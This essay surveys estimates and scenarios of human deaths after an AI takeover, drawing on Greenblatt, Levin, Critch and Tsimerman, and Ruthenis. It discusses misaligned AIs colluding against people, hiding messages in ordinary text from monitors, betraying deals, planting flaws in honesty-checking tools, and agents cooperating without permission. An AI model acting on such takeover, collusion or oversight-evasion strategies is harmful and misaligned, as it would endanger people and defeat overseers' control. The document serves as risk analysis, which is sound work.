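Greenblatt is least sure about how many people the takeover itself would kill, which could be most people or almost nobody. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have more reason to kill, because people could still fight back. But human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt answered that rulers whose income comes from minerals need few citizens, and that he still expects avoiding bloodshed to be the best strategy in many cases.

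### The price of sparing people

Industry causes the most deaths in Greenblatt's estimate, and it is also the cause an AI could avoid with the least sacrifice. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for people could be enough to save them.

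Such a peace might not save the Earth. Greenblatt points out that an AI could build at full speed until it had the means to make shelters, stop briefly to move people into them, and then boil the oceans. He thinks sparing the planet would delay the AI longer, though probably by less than a year and almost certainly by less than three. Both delays are trivial to a patient AI, but one that cared only a tiny amount about people might choose the shorter one. People would survive, but the planet would no longer be habitable. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources, but many people would regard that as death.

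Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have some small reason to keep people alive. They might care about people a little, or someone else, such as aliens they expect to meet in space, might reward them for sparing us. He also considers deals with distant civilisations that the AIs could reason about but never contact. He later guessed that such deals account for more of his optimism than the AIs' kindness does.

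This is the weakest part of his estimate. A commenter on the Redwood post put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. To make an AI care about people for their own sake, developers would have to get most of alignment right, and an AI that well aligned would probably not have taken over.

Another reader accepted that keeping people alive might take a billionth of an AI's resources but pointed out that a billionth could be an entire galaxy. An AI that slightly liked having people around might still prefer the galaxy every time, just as a shopper who likes peaches far more than apples doesn't spend one percent of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of the AI's resources, however large the total. He argued that even people who try hard to maximise total welfare mostly wouldn't kill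 everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought this was a fair description of people but a poor guide to AIs trained by trial and error.

During this discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35 percent, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction to about 25 percent. He didn't publish a new total, but if his other figures stay the same, his overall estimate of the chance of extinction rises to about a third.

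### How much of this could coordination prevent?

Greenblatt gives three reasons why slight concern for people might not be enough to protect them. An AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. It might never get round to helping, just as people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities. Or several AIs might be in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to stop.

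The race matters because it increases how much an AI loses by pausing. An AI with no rival loses almost nothing by pausing for a month, but in the earlier example of two economies that double monthly, the AI that paused alone lost a third of its eventual resources.

Greenblatt puts the chance that slight concern fails for any of the three reasons at about 20 percent, or 15 percent after allowing for AIs that care about people a great deal. He gives no separate figure for the race, so his estimates set only a rough ceiling on how much coordination would help. If the race accounted for the whole 15 percent, ending it would save people from industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13 percent, of takeovers. If the race accounted for only a tenth of the 15 percent, ending it would save them in just over 1 percent of takeovers.

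The ceiling also depends on how likely the AIs are to care about people at all. If the chance that they care slightly is 12 percent instead of 85, the ceiling falls to about 2 percent, because ending a race saves nobody if the AIs would let people die anyway. Someone who is pessimistic about AIs' motives should expect peace between them to lower the risk only a little, even if the peace is certain to hold.

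Coordination could do more if some AIs care about people and others don't, because one that cares can offer an indifferent one something in return for sparing people, as the aligned AIs do in two of the endings described earlier. Greenblatt later guessed that there is about a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. If three AIs each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one cared would be about 73 percent. But companies train their AIs in similar ways on similar data, so it might well be that either all three care or none do, and then having more AIs would help much less.

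Peace might also save people during the takeover. Greenblatt notes that with many rogue AIs in different situations, it is more likely that one would gain from mass killing, for example by starting a pandemic. Failed attempts could kill many people too. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* added that an AI that fears a rival's coup has a reason to attempt its own early, even with a risky plan. It might forge messages that start a nuclear war and rely on a few robots to rebuild. AIs that trusted each other could wait for a safer plan, which might also kill fewer people.

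Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, far below the worst case in the 2022 famine simulations. He saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill as many people as in that worst case. He added that the winter would arrive while AI was transforming the economy, with unclear effects on the death toll. AIs might be able to feed people without sunlight, but they would have to want to.

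### Dying in a complete peace

Christiano believes war between AIs is the most likely cause of human deaths after an AI takeover. If he is right, peace between them would remove the largest danger, but people could still die from other causes.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI might lead to the death of all or almost all people. In one story, nobody sets out to kill people. Robots become so capable and likeable that many countries grant them legal rights. The robots take over most jobs and soon do most of the buying and selling. Land then earns more when used for solar panels and other machine infrastructure than for crops. Farming declines, food becomes scarce, and pollution that harms only people rises in some regions. People protest, but they now have little money and few votes. The machines kill those who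 turn violent, and most of the rest starve within a few years.

In this scenario, nobody seizes power illegally, and the AIs have no quarrel with each other that an agreement could settle. Each sale of a field may even benefit both buyer and seller. As with Hanson's retirees, the danger is that AIs outbid people for farmland, but here people go extinct as a result.

In another of their stories, two AIs announce together that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. They win a war against the people who resist and make life pleasant for the survivors. Then they quietly build an economy that needs no human workers and harvest the biosphere, including people, as fuel and building material for new machines. Nothing in the story suggests that the two AIs ever fight each other, and the peace between them makes the harvest easier.

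Waste heat could have the same result. By the earlier calculation, growing industry would make the planet much too hot for people long before the oceans boiled, whether rivals or partners owned the factories. Peace might delay this but wouldn't prevent it unless the AIs agreed to stop expanding their industry or move it into space.

Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely any of their stories are. They wrote the stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. The starvation story depends on a long series of political choices, and governments could stop it by protecting farmland at any point before people lost their votes. The story of the two AIs is harder to stop, since people have already lost the war.

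### Would survivors be few or many?

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if AI takes over, far more than Greenblatt does. He thinks a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone.

People who saw the oceans start to heat up would fight, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids can also keep deaths low for a long time and then fail all at once, causing deaths to soar. Levin compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few accidents fall between those extremes. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would give up by sparing people, because present systems that defy their users often seem confused or malicious.

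His point about resistance matters for the hopeful argument because an AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them if they attacked its factories, and a peace treaty with another AI would not prevent that. To keep people from fighting, the AIs would have to hold back their industry before it alarmed anyone, and they would give up more by doing that than by building shelters at the last minute. On the other hand, a superintelligence that had already taken over would have more control than the pilot of a falling airliner, and might be able to disarm people without killing them.

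The methods behind the two estimates are more similar than the headline figures make them look. Overall, Levin gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8 percent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle case, expected deaths are 29 + 4 = 33 percent of people. The first two cases have a combined chance of 37 percent, so the expected share of people killed if one of them happens is 33/37, or 89 percent.

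This reconstruction matches his figure exactly, but it counts a takeover only if AI kills more than 1 percent of people, while Greenblatt's average includes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 10 of Levin's 63 points were such takeovers, his figure would fall from 89 to about 70 percent. The two would still disagree, because Levin thinks extinction or near-extinction is much more likely than Greenblatt does.

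### Might the AIs unite against people?

The comparison so far assumes that AIs take over. But AIs that are good at making agreements with each other might also be more likely to take over.

Some people hope to control misaligned AIs by playing them off against each other. If AIs have different goals, one that supervises another has no obvious reason to protect it. Thane Ruthenis argues against this plan in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. He mentions tools described earlier, such as inspecting code and building a joint successor, and adds that AIs could use ordinary text to hide messages that only another superintelligence would notice. But he thinks his argument holds without any of these.

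He mainly argues that powerful parties talk more often with each other than with the weak, and understand each other better. For example, two rival colonial powers might have just discovered a tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the power considers it. But before it meets the tribe again, the two powers meet several times to argue over borders and trade. One hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage. The other makes a better offer, which the tribe never gets a chance to match because it isn't part of these talks. The powers end up dividing the tribe's land between them, even though they may still hate each other.

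A commenter on the post objected that in colonial history, European powers fought each other constantly and Native American peoples allied with one or another. Those choices seem to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. The commenter also expected that some AIs would be partly aligned and that these would form a natural coalition with people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly point out that small states often gain influence by joining a larger group.

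The history partly supports both sides. Rivalry among the powerful gave weaker peoples room to bargain, but it seldom saved their independence, and Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off. Advanced AIs could also end their rivalry if they coordinate as well as the hopeful argument says. People could then no longer ally with one AI against another, so the historical alliances are reassuring only if we expect less peace among AIs than that argument promises.

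Another commenter thought developers could prevent plotting by giving each copy of an AI a single task and wiping its memory afterwards. This would make a conspiracy harder to organise. But companies increasingly want agents that work for long periods and remember what they have done, and the agents METR described in August 2026 had found ways to cooperate without permission.

### Could people make the better offer?

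In a discussion under Kokotajlo's (2025) *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Lukas Finnveden argued that if several superintelligences exist and none is aligned, they will probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and share what they gain. GideonF replied that one superintelligence might do better by helping people defeat the others in exchange for, say, 80 percent of the reachable universe.

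Suppose three AIs would split everything equally after a successful takeover, so each would get a third. An offer of 80 percent from people to one of them is better if that AI thinks it has more than a 42 percent chance of collecting, since 0.42 × 80 is about a third of 100. If the joint takeover might fail, the AI should accept a lower chance of collecting.

Ruthenis answered that people couldn't hold a superintelligence to such a deal, because it would betray them once it no longer needed their help, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would contain a hidden flaw. Finnveden agreed that an alliance of AIs was not certain, but he doubted that people would credibly offer a large share of the future.

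People might have more success with a smaller deal, in which an AI reports a plot while people can still switch the plotters off, and they pay it afterwards. They would need to check its evidence, but they wouldn't have to trust it with an army. A modest payment could be enough if the AI had limited wants, and human courts could help make the promise credible. One informer might expose the whole group, so every plotter would have to worry about all the others. The deal would work only while people could tell good evidence from a superintelligence's attempt to frame a rival, and it would not tempt an AI that wanted most of the universe.

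An alliance could also deprive people of their defences. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, whose essay prompted the discussion, argued that better defensive technology, such as sensors and air filters against disease, could make a takeover much harder. Abram Demski replied that by then AIs would be inventing this technology, and the best ones, if allied, could avoid inventing whatever would stop them. Tom Davidson thought people might detect this by asking human experts for promising ideas and checking whether the AIs had missed important ones. Kokotajlo expected the AIs to do enough visible work on defence that people couldn't agree on whether they were holding back. If he is right, rivalry among the AIs would help people mainly because one AI might build defences that the others would not.

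### When the two effects cancel out

Good coordination between AIs could thus make a takeover less deadly and also more likely. To compare these effects, multiply the chance of a takeover by the share of people it would kill on average:

expected deaths = chance of takeover × average share killed

Suppose that without much coordination the chance of a takeover is 20 percent and it would kill 50 percent of people on average. Now suppose better coordination lowers the deaths to 40 percent but raises the chance of a takeover to 25 percent. Then

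0.20 × 0.50 = 0.25 × 0.40 = 10 percent

and peace between the AIs hasn't saved anyone on average. If the chance of a takeover had risen only to 22 percent, expected deaths would have fallen to 8.8 percent. If it had risen to 30 percent, they would have climbed to 12 percent.

Nobody has measured either effect, and the figures are only an illustration, but they show that proportional changes matter. A fall in deaths from 50 to 40 percent offsets a takeover becoming a quarter more likely. If deaths instead fall ten points from Levin's 89 percent, a rise in the chance of a takeover from 20 to about 22.5 percent cancels the benefit.

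The sum also counts only deaths. People who survived a takeover would still have lost control of their future, probably for good. Someone who cares about that should prefer the left-hand side of the equation, because the right-hand side has more takeovers.

### Wars without a takeover

Peace would also prevent deaths in wars that AIs fight on behalf of governments. Greenblatt's estimates leave out these deaths because no AI has seized power in those wars.

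Critch and Tsimerman describe how such a war might start. Automation makes countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose by fighting. Their armies station millions of AI-controlled drones along the borders. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening the rules for when the drones must attack. One fleet's automatic response then crosses a line set by another country and triggers a larger response. The exchanges spread into a war that kills almost everyone, and the machines keep fighting as the people they were defending die out.

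Suppose such a war has a 5 percent chance of happening without a takeover and would kill 20 percent of people on average. This raises expected deaths from the earlier 10 percent of people to 11 percent. If coordination cut the chance of war to 1 percent, war would add only 0.2 percentage points instead of one, for a total of 10.2 percent. The difference is 64 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so better coordination could save lives even where its effects on the risk of takeover cancel out.

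The AIs could save those lives only if governments let them negotiate. Two military AIs could compare their rules before a crisis and find the ones that would trigger each other. But the drones in this story have orders to attack and no authority to negotiate. National leaders could change those orders, and some want to, but they fear that their citizens would see backing down as weak.
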